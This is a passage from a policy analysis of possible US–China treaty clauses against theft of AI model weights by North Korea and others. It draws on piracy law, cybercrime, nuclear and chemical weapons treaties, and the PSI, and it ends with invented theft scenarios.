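| Passing on | A broker who sells a second copy | The number of copies can grow without a new theft |
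| Sheltering | A government that ignores the hackers' rented office | Hackers move to whichever country leaves them alone |

The list needs to name copying separately because of insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who took money to look up a licence plate had not broken the main federal law against hacking, because his job gave him access to the database. A North Korean IT worker at an AI developer could try the same defence. The defence is weaker if the worker got the job by fraud, and American trade-secret law would probably apply anyway, but a rule against copying without permission avoids the dispute over whether access was authorised.

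Receiving or running a stolen model is harder to prohibit fairly, since people can do either without knowing the model was stolen. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Some of the people who downloaded them may well have thought that Meta had released them to everyone. A rule should therefore apply only to people who know that the developer has not given permission.

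One way to write the rule follows. It is only an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> **Illustrative conduct clause.** Each Party shall prohibit any person, including an official of any State, from knowingly doing any of the following without the permission of the developer that holds an AI model's unpublished weights: (a) breaking into a computer system to obtain the weights; (b) copying them; (c) acquiring, holding or running a copy; or (d) passing a copy to anyone else. Each Party shall take effective measures to prevent and stop these acts in its territory, and shall not knowingly shelter anyone who commits them. Weights remain unpublished until the developer itself makes them public.

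### California's version

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include unauthorised access to a model's weights and their "exfiltration", which means copying them out of the developer's systems. The law defines these incidents by the act, so the requirement applies whether the culprit is a student or an army.

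The law has another limit. A theft counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, or less if someone is in imminent danger. If North Korea quietly copied a model and used it to rob banks, this part of the law would not require a report. An international rule that borrowed the definition should leave out the injury condition, because other governments need to hear about a theft while they can still look for the copy.

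SB 53 also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from the "catastrophic risks" that developers must consider, according to the statutory text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). This exception does not apply to the definition of weight theft, but negotiators in Washington and Beijing would probably want one that did.

### Piracy and the *Achille Lauro*

The law of the sea once had a problem much like the non-state clause's. Article 101 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, quoted in the United Nations' *Legal Framework for the Repression of Piracy Under UNCLOS*, limits piracy to acts committed "for private ends" by people on a private ship or aircraft. On the high seas, they must also attack another ship or aircraft. A warship can count as a pirate ship only if its crew has mutinied. A navy that robs a merchant ship on its government's orders is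 therefore not committing piracy, though it may be breaking other rules.

In October 1985 four Palestinian gunmen seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* off Egypt and demanded that Israel free 50 prisoners. They killed Leon Klinghoffer, an American passenger. President Reagan called the hijacking piracy, and US prosecutors obtained arrest warrants that included the charge. But the treaty definition of piracy requires a second ship and "private ends". The gunmen had boarded as passengers, and they had a political aim. Some lawyers think "private ends" excludes political aims, while others think it excludes only acts that a state has authorised.

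Governments responded by adopting a new treaty in Rome in March 1988, usually called the SUA Convention after the words "suppression of unlawful acts" in its title. Under Article 3, "any person" who unlawfully and intentionally seizes a ship by force commits an offence, as does anyone who commits certain other acts. The port industry's summary, IAPH's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts*, describes the treaty as a way around the limits of piracy law, which covered only attacks involving another ship, for private ends, on the high seas. A country that finds a suspect on its territory must either extradite the suspect or send the case to its own prosecutors.

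In 2002 Lei Shi, a Chinese cook on a Taiwanese-owned fishing boat registered in the Seychelles, killed the captain and first mate and took control of the boat. The US Coast Guard intercepted it near Hawaii, and an American court convicted Shi under the statute that carries out the 1988 convention. No second ship was involved, and prosecutors did not need to classify Shi's motive. Haines (2021), in *The MS Achille Lauro Hijacking*, sees evidence that the new law could be much more useful than the old law of piracy.

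Under Article 2, the treaty does not apply to a warship, or to a state's ship when it is serving as a naval auxiliary or on customs or police work. This does not exclude every official. A secret agent who seized a ferry from inside would still be "any person", whereas a destroyer that captured the ferry would probably fall outside the treaty. A 2005 protocol added the same exclusions for armed forces as the Terrorist Bombings Convention, so the Reconnaissance General Bureau could try to rely on them.

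The phrase "any person" is worth copying in an AI agreement, but without the 2005 exclusion. The original exclusion of warships is a more useful model because it removes certain objects from the treaty without exempting everyone who works for a military. A drafter could similarly exclude weights held on military networks, leaving their theft to ordinary counter-intelligence, while still protecting companies' weights from theft by anyone.

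### How far "any person" reaches

The International Court of Justice has interpreted the same phrase, "any person", in the 1999 convention on terrorist financing. In Ukraine's case against Russia, it held that the phrase covers state agents as well as people acting privately (*Summary of the Judgment of 8 November 2019*, 2019). But it held that the convention does not address financing by a state itself. An official's offence therefore does not automatically put the state in breach, although every party must take steps to prevent and suppress the offence, whoever commits it.

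On this reasoning, the specimen clause would oblige China to stop a North Korean officer who was stealing weights from an office in Shenyang, whatever the officer's orders. North Korea would have no obligations under the clause unless it joined the agreement. If it did join, its failure to prohibit and stop the theft would breach the clause, but the theft itself would not necessarily count as North Korea's own breach.

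In 2007 the same court read the Genocide Convention more broadly, and held that a duty to prevent genocide implies a duty not to commit it. Drafters should not rely on a court to read an agreement about a model file as broadly. If they want to bind governments directly, they need a separate sentence stating that no party shall itself commit any of the listed acts. The specimen clause comes close, since it requires each government to prohibit its own officials from committing them.

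### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

The UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in December 2024, after a campaign Russia started. The convention opened for signature in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. China, Russia and North Korea signed that day, according to *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database. The United States has not signed, and neither have South Korea and Japan, two frequent targets of North Korean hackers.

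The convention is not yet in force. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) counts 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications the treaty needs. While a signatory decides whether to ratify, it must avoid defeating the convention's purpose but does not have to carry it out. The United States belongs to an older cybercrime treaty, the Budapest Convention of 2001, but China, Russia and North Korea do not. So no treaty specifically on cybercrime currently binds both the United States and China.

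The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) prints the convention's full text, which is a good test of how existing offences would apply to a stolen model. Article 7 requires each party to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right", which covers ordinary break-ins. A state may limit the offence to cases in which the intruder gets past security measures, as Azerbaijan has done. The narrower version might not cover an insider with a valid password.

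Article 13 looks more promising because its title mentions theft, but it requires the "loss of property" to another person, and copying a model leaves the developer with the original. A prosecutor could argue that the developer has lost exclusive use of a valuable asset, and the convention's definition of property includes intangible assets. But a defence lawyer would point out that the article was plainly meant to cover emptied bank accounts.

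Article 17, on laundering, works better because it covers acquiring, possessing or using property that a person knows, on receiving it, to be the proceeds of crime. If weights are property, this covers both the buyer in Pyongyang and the unit that runs the model. But a state's duty to criminalize these acts is subject to the basic concepts of its legal system, and a state whose law requires it may exempt the person who committed the original crime. If the break-in happened abroad, it must also have been a crime where it took place, a condition that is met when the victim is in California.

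The convention does not exclude state officers, but two provisions let governments protect them. Article 21 leaves legal defences to domestic law. The other is the phrase "without right", which also appears in the Budapest Convention. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains that the phrase leaves room for acts under "lawful government authority", for example to protect national security. The report is not a binding interpretation even of that treaty, but the UN's drafters used the same phrase knowing how others understood it. An Associated Press story in The Independent reported that human rights advocates tried to have it removed during the negotiations because they thought it gave governments too much freedom.

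An American court would not have to accept an order from Pyongyang as a "right" to enter an American company's network, though a North Korean court surely would. The convention therefore lets each country prosecute foreign government hackers while excusing its own, much as national criminal laws already do. This could still help an American developer, who mainly needs Chinese police to treat a North Korean officer as a criminal, because the convention would allow them to.

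The treaty would not clearly force China to prosecute a North Korean who stole a model. Article 22 would require China to have jurisdiction over crimes committed on its territory. But if a North Korean in Pyongyang broke into a developer's systems and later moved to Shenyang, China could choose whether to give its courts jurisdiction. The duty to prosecute when refusing extradition covers only a country's own nationals, whom many states never extradite. The 1988 ship-safety treaty is stricter because it covers any suspect found in the country.

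Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that a state that refused to cooperate could face a case at the World Court. But parties may opt out of that procedure, and all three countries that have ratified the convention have done so.

Governments are due to discuss a protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention in January, and they could use it to add a specific offence of stealing model weights. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China has proposed offences involving intellectual property. China also wants companies to be potentially liable for providing technical support or payment services if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using those services. That could include a hosting company that rented servers to the thieves.

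Britain's first test is whether the convention is insufficient and other international rules leave a real gap. An offence of copying weights would have a fair chance of passing that test because of the problem with Article 13. But the same negotiations include Chinese and Russian proposals on false information and extremism that Western governments are unlikely to accept, and the United States has not signed the parent treaty. A short bilateral clause would therefore be easier to agree.

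### Letting hackers use a country's territory

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on voluntary norms for how states should behave online. Under one norm, states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for "internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. Later that year, the General Assembly called on all UN members to be guided by the group's report.

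The term "internationally wrongful act" covers almost the opposite cases from a non-state clause. It means a breach of international law by a state, so a private gang's theft does not qualify unless a state is legally responsible for it. A theft by North Korean officers in Shenyang could qualify if stealing the weights broke a rule of international law, but lawyers disagree about whether espionage does. The specimen clause avoids both problems by listing the acts that a government must stop.

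"Knowingly" is a sensible limit, because no government can watch every server. A second UN expert group said in 2021 that a state which learns of such activity should take reasonable steps within its capacity, and that receiving a complaint does not by itself make the state responsible for the attack. China could therefore investigate a rented office without admitting responsibility.

A binding version of the duty is much older. In 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, killing dozens of sailors. The World Court never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. A government can therefore be liable for what it knowingly tolerates, even when nobody can identify the culprit. This precedent would be useful after a theft by hackers using false names.

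Tolerating hackers is partly a political choice for a government. Just Security describes how Russia, the cybercrime convention's original sponsor, employs state hackers and also tolerates criminal groups, whose activities help it deny responsibility. A duty not to shelter thieves would have some effect on a country that wanted good relations with the victim, but much less on Russia, which would not be a party to a US–China agreement in any case.

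### Would the rule bind American and Chinese spies?

The main objection to a conduct clause is that it would restrict Washington's and Beijing's own intelligence services. Each government has good reasons to want the other's unreleased models. Its experts could test what a model can do, look for weaknesses in systems that the other side's army uses, or save years of research. No general treaty prohibits peacetime espionage, and the intelligence services would strongly advise against signing the first one. *Global re-framing of cybercrime* notes that some scholars also leave out state espionage, counting cyber espionage as cybercrime only when no state actor commits it.

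Espionage can also help an agreement work. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited each side from interfering with the satellites that photographed its bases. If the United States and China agreed to limit their most dangerous AI work, each would want to know what was happening in the other's laboratories. They could learn most of this from emails, test results and electricity use. Omitting item (a), on breaking in, would let both countries' intelligence services keep looking as long as they did not take the weights. Police could not then act under the agreement on a break-in alone, though ordinary hacking laws would still cover it.

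A rule that bound intelligence services would also require China to give up more than the United States, since American spies have fewer secret weights to steal in China. Washington might welcome such a rule, and Beijing would refuse it for the same reason. Negotiators have at least three ways to deal with this.

**An exception for parties** would exempt the official services of the signatory states from the clause. The two governments could then go on stealing from each other while both acted against North Korea. This would work in a closed agreement between two countries, but in an open treaty North Korea could join and claim the exception. The exception would also make it harder for Beijing to argue that the clause is not directed against North Korea, since only the two governments that wrote it would be exempt.

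**A ban only on theft followed by transfer** would let a spy service keep what it stole but not pass it on. It would slow the spread of copies and would cover a Chinese agency that handed an American model to a Chinese company. It would do little about North Korea, because the Reconnaissance General Bureau could steal a model and run it on its own servers without transferring it to anyone. Defining "transfer" as any movement across a border would cover that case, but also nearly every theft by American and Chinese spies.

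**Silence on espionage** would keep the general words without adding "including an official of any State" or a promise about governments' own conduct. States have long accepted this kind of ambiguity. The 1961 convention on diplomatic relations never mentions spying, although many embassies house spies, and it lets the host country expel any diplomat without giving a reason. But silence would not fully protect the two governments. Under the World Court's reading of "any person", China would still have to suppress thefts by its own officers, and the United States could accuse it of failing to do so.

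Leaving the parties' own spying out of the agreement is still the most realistic choice. China has already signed a cybercrime convention that does not mention its own spies, and the United States has belonged to one for about twenty years. Both countries would probably keep stealing some secrets and accusing each other of it, as they do now, but they would also have an agreed reason to act against third parties. The danger is that an accusation of Chinese or American theft could end the cooperation before it has dealt with a single North Korean case.

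### Proving a theft

Under a conduct clause, the victim does not have to prove whom the thief works for. If an American developer can trace its stolen weights to a server in Shenyang, China has a duty to act, whether the server's customer is a gang or an army. Under a non-state or sanctioned-state clause, the parties would first have to argue about whom the thief works for.

It is often difficult to prove that North Korea carried out a hack. In February 2018 hackers disrupted computers during the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of their software resembled North Korean work. Researchers at Kaspersky, the Russian security company, found that someone had forged one of the clues pointing to North Korea. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. A government that wanted to protect North Korea could cite this case whenever the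 evidence consisted of code resembling earlier North Korean work.

Investigators must still prove the copying, and they may disagree about the evidence. Kaspersky's *Operationalizing the UN Convention against Cybercrime* calls for forensic tools and methods that courts in different countries would recognise. Kaspersky sells such expertise, so it has an interest in the subject, but courts do lack these shared tools and methods. The best American evidence may also come from intercepted messages or a hacked North Korean computer, and the agencies will not want to show Beijing how they got it. The 2015 UN experts agreed that accusations against states should be substantiated, but they did not settle how much a government must disclose.

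An exact copy is easy to identify by its hash, a short code that a standard program computes from a file and that changes if even one number in the file changes. The developer could give Chinese police the hash, and they could check a seized drive without receiving the model from the developer. If the thief had trained the model further, the hash would no longer match, and experts would have to compare the two sets of weights. That would be harder to do without showing the original to someone.

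Article 28 of the UN convention requires that police be able to remove data from a computer and to "make and retain copies" of it as evidence. This is normal procedure for emails or bank records, but if Chinese police seized a stolen frontier model, a Chinese government office would hold the file that Washington most wanted to keep from China. An agreement would need a special rule requiring police to record the file's hash, let the developer's experts confirm the match and then destroy every copy they found, though American officials would still have to trust that nobody had made another copy first.

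### The immunity of state officials

International law generally protects officials from prosecution in foreign courts for acts they perform for their state. The International Law Commission's 2022 draft on the subject lists exceptions for crimes such as genocide and torture, but not for hacking. A captured North Korean officer could therefore admit the theft and argue that only North Korea can be held responsible.

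Courts have not always accepted this when foreign agents commit crimes on their territory. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, killing a photographer. France admitted ordering the operation, but a New Zealand court still sent two agents to prison for manslaughter. The comparison with hacking is weaker because hackers usually stay abroad. In practice, the United States and China treat each other's hackers as ordinary criminals. The United States has charged Chinese officers several times, and in April 2025 police in the Chinese city of Harbin announced that they were seeking three people they described as US National Security Agency agents.

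Neither the United States nor China has conceded that its officers could be tried abroad, and the declaration that Trump, Xi and Putin signed in Shenzhen calls respect for officials' immunity paramount. The specimen clause mentions officials but does not remove their immunity. Drafters could add a sentence removing it, but that would expose American and Chinese officers to trial abroad as much as North Korean ones, and neither government would be likely to accept it.

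They could instead focus on the stolen copy. If a North Korean officer rents a server from a Chinese company, police can have the company disconnect it and delete the file without putting anyone on trial. China could also cancel the officer's visa. The hardest place to reach would be a server inside the North Korean embassy in Beijing. Chinese police could not lawfully enter and take the drive without the ambassador's consent, but China could cut the embassy's internet connection or expel the diplomats involved.

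## Clauses that cover every outsider

A government can also promise to keep model weights from everyone else, so nobody has to classify the recipient. In an any-recipient clause, the government promises not to let an item pass to anyone. A non-party clause restricts transfers to every state outside the agreement. Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons have used both for decades. Both clauses work against willing suppliers, but they stop thieves only if the holder must also guard the item. They can also block transfers to allies as strictly as transfers to North Korea.

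### "Any recipient whatsoever"

Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds the five countries the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Each promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever".

The wording came out of a dispute about allies. In the early 1960s Washington proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, and Moscow feared that this would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. A ban on transfers to other states might not have covered an alliance, which isn't a state. "Any recipient" covers alliances and other non-state groups, such as terrorist groups. It also covers the other nuclear powers, so the United States may not give Britain a finished warhead. North Korea's announced withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 did not change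 the five nuclear powers' promise, because it applies whoever the recipient is.

The second half of Article I is narrower because it forbids helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make or acquire the weapons but doesn't mention private groups. This is one reason the Security Council later needed resolution 1540. An AI agreement should therefore use the broad phrase throughout.

The wording about control would matter for AI too. The United States has kept nuclear bombs at air bases in several NATO countries for decades and maintains that this is not a transfer, because American forces keep custody of them. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 lists nuclear sharing among the arrangements that undermine non-proliferation. An American developer with a data centre in Japan could likewise argue that it had not transferred its model, because Japanese customers would use the model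 but only the developer could copy the weights. The argument is weaker for weights than for bombs, since a dishonest administrator can copy a file without moving anything that a guard would notice.

### The missing duty to guard

If thieves took a warhead from an American depot, the United States would not have transferred it, so Article I would not apply. The treaty requires inspections in most member countries, but the inspectors check whether a government is diverting nuclear material to weapons and do not guard the material.

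Governments covered theft in a separate treaty, the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It first dealt mainly with international shipments, but a 2005 amendment requires each party to protect civilian nuclear material at home against theft and to find and recover any that goes missing. China has accepted both the convention and the amendment. The amendment contains the same exclusion for military forces as the Terrorist Bombings Convention, but the exclusion would help North Korea less here, because the main duty falls on whoever holds the material and applies even if the thief is a soldier.

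The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018) notes that the duty in resolution 1540 to control weapons materials covers more than civilian materials and extends to storage and transport.

For model weights, the duty to guard would matter most, because developers rarely want to give away their most valuable file. The agreement would have to specify a level of protection, since "appropriate" security, the usual word in the nuclear rules, could mean anything from a password to an isolated building. If the agreement required defences against attacks in RAND's category OC4, it would cover a planned operation by the Reconnaissance General Bureau without mentioning North Korea.

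The clause should also require each government to make a serious effort to prevent theft, without requiring that it succeed. Otherwise every theft would put the victim's own government in breach. If a model were stolen from a US company, Washington would have a reason to hide the theft just when it needed Chinese police to look for the copy.

### Chemicals and the four countries outside

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, restricts trade with countries that have not joined it. It sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much ordinary industry needs them. Rautenbach and Kumar explain the rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

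| List | Examples | Sale to a state outside the convention |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, ricin, mustard gas | Forbidden |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, for dyeing textiles; DMMP, a flame retardant | Forbidden since 29 April 2000, except in some weak mixtures and packaged consumer goods |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, for plastics; triethanolamine, for cosmetics and cement | Allowed if the buyer's country certifies the use |

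The certificate for a Schedule 3 chemical must state that the chemical will be used peacefully and not resold, and must list the quantities and the names and addresses of the final users. Even members may trade Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. They must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, at least 30 days beforehand.

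In August 2025 the convention had 193 parties and four countries remained outside it, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan* (2025). North Korea, Egypt and South Sudan had never signed, and Israel had signed in 1993 but not ratified. Israel and Egypt are among the largest recipients of American military aid, but American export regulations (eCFR) ban exports of Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 chemicals to every state outside the convention. For example, an American company may not sell thiodiglycol to a dye works in either Israel or North Korea.

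Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the OPCW, credit the trade rules with encouraging countries to join. This is plausible, because a country with a chemical industry wants suppliers and customers. The rules have not persuaded North Korea to join, and it did not formally respond when the OPCW tried to make contact in the year to August 2025. Israel, which has also not joined, sent six observers to the members' conference.

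A non-party clause also stops covering a state once it joins. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and its forces used sarin again in 2017. North Korea does sign treaties, most recently the UN cybercrime convention. An AI agreement with such a clause would therefore need conditions for entry, such as inspections, or North Korea could escape the clause by joining.

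The bigger difference is that the Chemical Weapons Convention excludes four countries, whereas an agreement between only the United States and China would exclude the other 191 members of the United Nations.

The schedules are worth copying. Negotiators could require members to keep the most dangerous weights at home and let them share less dangerous ones with other members. But certificates would work badly for models. A factory uses up its phosgene, so an official can compare deliveries with production. Someone who buys a model can copy it for North Korea and still have the original to show an inspector.

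### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, which was carrying 15 Scud-type missiles from North Korea to Yemen. Spain and the United States had no legal basis to seize the missiles, so they let the ship go. Partly in response, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its participants make a promise, which isn't legally binding, to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related materials within the limits of national and international law. By June 2018, 105 countries and the Holy See had made this promise, according to the Congressional Research Service.

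The initiative avoids the gap in a non-state clause by naming both kinds of actor. It applies to shipments to and from "states or non-state actors of proliferation concern". Under the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018), an actor meets the description in two steps:

1. It is engaged in proliferation, either by trying to develop or acquire chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them, or by selling, receiving or facilitating transfers of such items.
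2. The participants involved "establish" that it should be subject to interdiction.

North Korea easily meets the factual part. But the United States, Britain and France also develop nuclear weapons and missiles, and no participant would call them a proliferation concern. The second step, deciding who is a concern, therefore settles who is covered. Participants have no common list and no outside body reviews the decision, so different groups of them could classify the same country differently. An AI agreement that applied to "states or non-state actors of AI theft concern" would bring back the problem of the "rogue state" label, and Beijing and Washington would have to agree on North Korea case by case.

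China has given mainly legal reasons for staying out of the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). In December 2003 its foreign ministry acknowledged the participants' worries about proliferation but mentioned international concern about the "legitimacy, effectiveness and impact" of their methods, according to China Daily's *FM stresses nation's proliferation stance* (2003). Two years later Zhang Yan, then the ministry's head of arms control, said China shared the initiative's aims. Zhang said the main obstacle was that participants had not completely ruled out interceptions beyond what international law allows (UPI's *China Won't Sign On To PSI* (2005)).

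UPI also cited security analysts who attributed China's reluctance to North Korea. The initiative's first members had named North Korea as a country of particular concern, and its ships were obvious targets. China's legal concern seems real as well, since it had the word "interdict" removed from resolution 1540. But *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* (Su, 2012), written from a Chinese perspective, found that the participants' actions had been largely consistent with international law. China was still outside the initiative in 2018. If legality had been its only concern, it would probably have softened its position by then.

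China did not object to stopping North Korean smuggling as such. Another arms control official, Liu Jieyi, told a reporter that North Korea would not be allowed to use China to evade sanctions, but he also expressed serious reservations about the initiative (Dawn). An AI rule that each government enforces in its own territory would fit this position much better than one that lets a group of countries intercept other people's property.

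Much of the initiative's method would also be useless against file theft, because its participants search ships, aircraft and cargo, while a stolen model can cross a border over the internet. The Congressional Research Service notes that participants cannot legally intercept government transport, so they would have no right to search a North Korean government aircraft even if an officer aboard were carrying the model on a drive.

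### How draft AI treaties treat non-members

The first article of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) follows Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. Members must not build superintelligence or allow anyone in their jurisdiction to work towards it. They must also "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to enforce the ban on outsiders, though they do not have to enforce it themselves.

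*Article I*, a closely related draft on the website for the MIRI leaders' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies that duty to development "by and within non-Party states and jurisdictions". "By and within" covers both a government laboratory and a private group in the same country, so nobody has to decide which is responsible. "Jurisdictions" would let a treaty cover Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made, without calling it a state.

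For countries that stay out, Scher and colleagues would begin with export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. If an outsider still tried to build superintelligence, members could restrict trade, freeze assets or refuse visas. In an emergency, or after exhausting the alternatives, they could use narrow cyber or military attacks. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that such a coalition could work without every country if it controlled advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. This argument is reasonable for training a model, which needs thousands of chips, but much weaker for running a stolen one.

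These measures depend on what an outsider does rather than how it is labeled, so they would cover North Korea if it tried to train a superintelligence. Using a copied model to rob banks would not by itself trigger them. The provision closest to a duty to guard models against theft is the article on chip facilities, under which a technical body would coordinate security standards at monitored sites.

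MIRI's rules on leaving are much stricter than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A departing member must give a year's notice rather than three months', and the others may use that year to make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence. This would make it harder for a country to join, collect the benefits and then leave with the hardware.

### A specimen outsider clause

The clause below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It combines the nuclear treaty's broad wording on recipients with a duty to guard AI models.

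> **Illustrative outsider clause.** Each Party shall not transfer the unpublished weights of a covered AI model, or control over them, to any recipient except one in its own territory that it has approved to hold the weights, and shall prevent any person under its jurisdiction from doing so. Each Party shall require every developer in its territory to guard such weights against copying by anyone without the developer's permission, to a standard the Parties set together. A developer that runs a model abroad but keeps sole control of its weights has not transferred them. Publication by the developer is not a transfer. The Parties shall decide together which models are covered.

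Under the clause, the United States promises to keep American model weights from all foreigners, including the Chinese, and China makes the same promise about weights in China. For example, a Chinese company could not sell its unpublished model to a North Korean ministry, a Russian bank or a British university.

The clause leaves intelligence services free to steal, so both governments would find it easier to sign than a conduct-based definition. But it also limits how much China would have to help. If officers in Pyongyang copied a model directly from California, the question under the clause would be whether the developer had guarded it properly, and China would have no duty to act. If the thieves first stored the copy on a server in Shenyang, China would have to stop them from sending it on, because they would be under its jurisdiction.

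### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 the United States tried to bar all foreigners from using two AI models. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Three days later the company received an order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

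Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig wrote in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies now had to consider whether they needed a way to check their users' nationality. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The company had an obvious commercial interest in arguing, as it did, that the weaknesses found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too.

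Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) records that the government soon lifted the controls on both models, on 30 June. MacCarthy and Schonander, writing two weeks later, agreed that the controls on Fable had been lifted but reported that Washington still limited Mythos to approved American users. Both accounts could be right if a separate approval arrangement replaced the formal order.

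The order dealt with using the models, not with copying their weights. A hacker doesn't need an account to steal weights, so cutting off foreign customers does little to stop theft. A nationality rule also wouldn't reliably exclude North Koreans, because an IT worker from Pyongyang who applies under a stolen American identity would pass a simple document check. The same rule would deny access to an honest Canadian engineer. A better test for a duty to guard weights is whether a person needs to handle them, which most employees don't.

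### What allies would lose

A ban on transferring weights would hurt allies much less than the June order, because they could still use the models. Under the specimen clause, a British hospital could open an account, and an American developer could serve Japanese customers from a data centre in Osaka. But neither Britain nor Japan could obtain its own copy of the weights. That would matter to a government that wanted to run a model on a secret military network, or that feared Washington might cut it off, which is hard to dismiss after June 2026.

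A clause that shuts out friendly countries can also help North Korea. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help organisations protect themselves against attacks that its Mythos model had made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that the project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. If banks and exchanges outside the United States lost this help, they would be easier for North Korea to rob. A rule on model weights should therefore allow defensive access.

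Washington might ask for an exception for its closest allies. Beijing would probably object that this favours geopolitical interests over non-proliferation, the same criticism its white paper makes of the plan to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. It could then demand an exception for Pakistan or Russia, and each exception would create another place from which North Korea might steal a copy of a model.

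### China's open models

The specimen clause covers only unpublished weights because China would almost certainly reject anything broader. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see American pressure to stop publishing models as an attempt to hold back its industry. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper, writing in The Wire China, add that Chinese officials value open models for modernising industry and softening the effect of American chip controls. They report that 41 percent of the models downloaded from Hugging Face, the largest Western site for sharing them, come from Chinese companies. The Trump administration has also endorsed open models, so it too would have reasons to object to a ban on publishing them.

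The exception would let a developer publish its secret model for the whole world, including North Korea, even though the developer could not give a single copy to the British government. Negotiators could remove this inconsistency by forbidding the publication of models above an agreed level of danger, but that would turn a modest agreement about theft into a dispute over China's industrial policy.

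Loke and Casper also write that open models have consistently been a few months behind the best closed ones. If that continues, guarding a secret model would delay North Korea's access to a given ability by only a few months. The delay would still be useful because software companies could use the time to fix weaknesses found with the new model.

### The cartel charge

If the two leading AI powers agreed to keep their best models to themselves, governments in India, Brazil or France could call them a cartel, a group of suppliers that agree to limit what others can buy. China would find the charge particularly awkward, because it often makes similar ones. Its white paper opposes "discriminatory and exclusive rules" written by certain blocs of countries for new fields such as AI. In a statement at a training course on resolution 1540, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that export control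 should not become "a tool for unilateral bullying". In the 1960s Beijing denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a superpower plot to keep a nuclear monopoly.

The charge would be stronger against MIRI's draft. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the executive council, which could veto the technical body's decisions and would have to approve any amendment. Larger training runs in any member country would need permission from both American and Chinese inspectors. MIRI answers that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so somebody must be able to stop it. Even a government that accepted this might ask why those two countries should decide.

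The specimen clause would restrict outsiders much less. It would not stop a French or Indian company from training its own model, and the United States and China would not share weights with each other. It mostly protects files that companies already keep secret. The duty to guard them takes nothing away from other countries and would probably meet little opposition.

Other governments would mainly resent the ban on transfers, because it would apply even when a developer wanted to sell. Negotiators could soften the ban by letting each party approve foreign partners that met the same security standard. But China might well approve Russia, North Korea's other ally, which could then give North Korea a copy of a model without any theft.

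## Four draft clauses tried on five thefts

None of the four draft clauses covers all five thefts below. The conduct clause comes closest and misses only the developer that willingly sells its own model to North Korea. The criminal gang's theft is the only one that the non-state clause clearly covers. Combining parts of the clauses works better, but even then China would have almost no duty to act against hackers who stay in Pyongyang and never use a Chinese server.

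### The cases and the results

The five cases are invented, and the United States and China are the only parties.

1. Officers of the Reconnaissance General Bureau in Pyongyang hack an American laboratory and copy its best model.
2. A North Korean programmer living in Shenyang gets a remote job with an American developer under a false name and copies its weights.
3. A criminal gang in Guangzhou with no state behind it steals an American model, spends three weeks looking for a buyer and sells it to Pyongyang.
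4. A Chinese developer knowingly sells its own unpublished model to a North Korean ministry.
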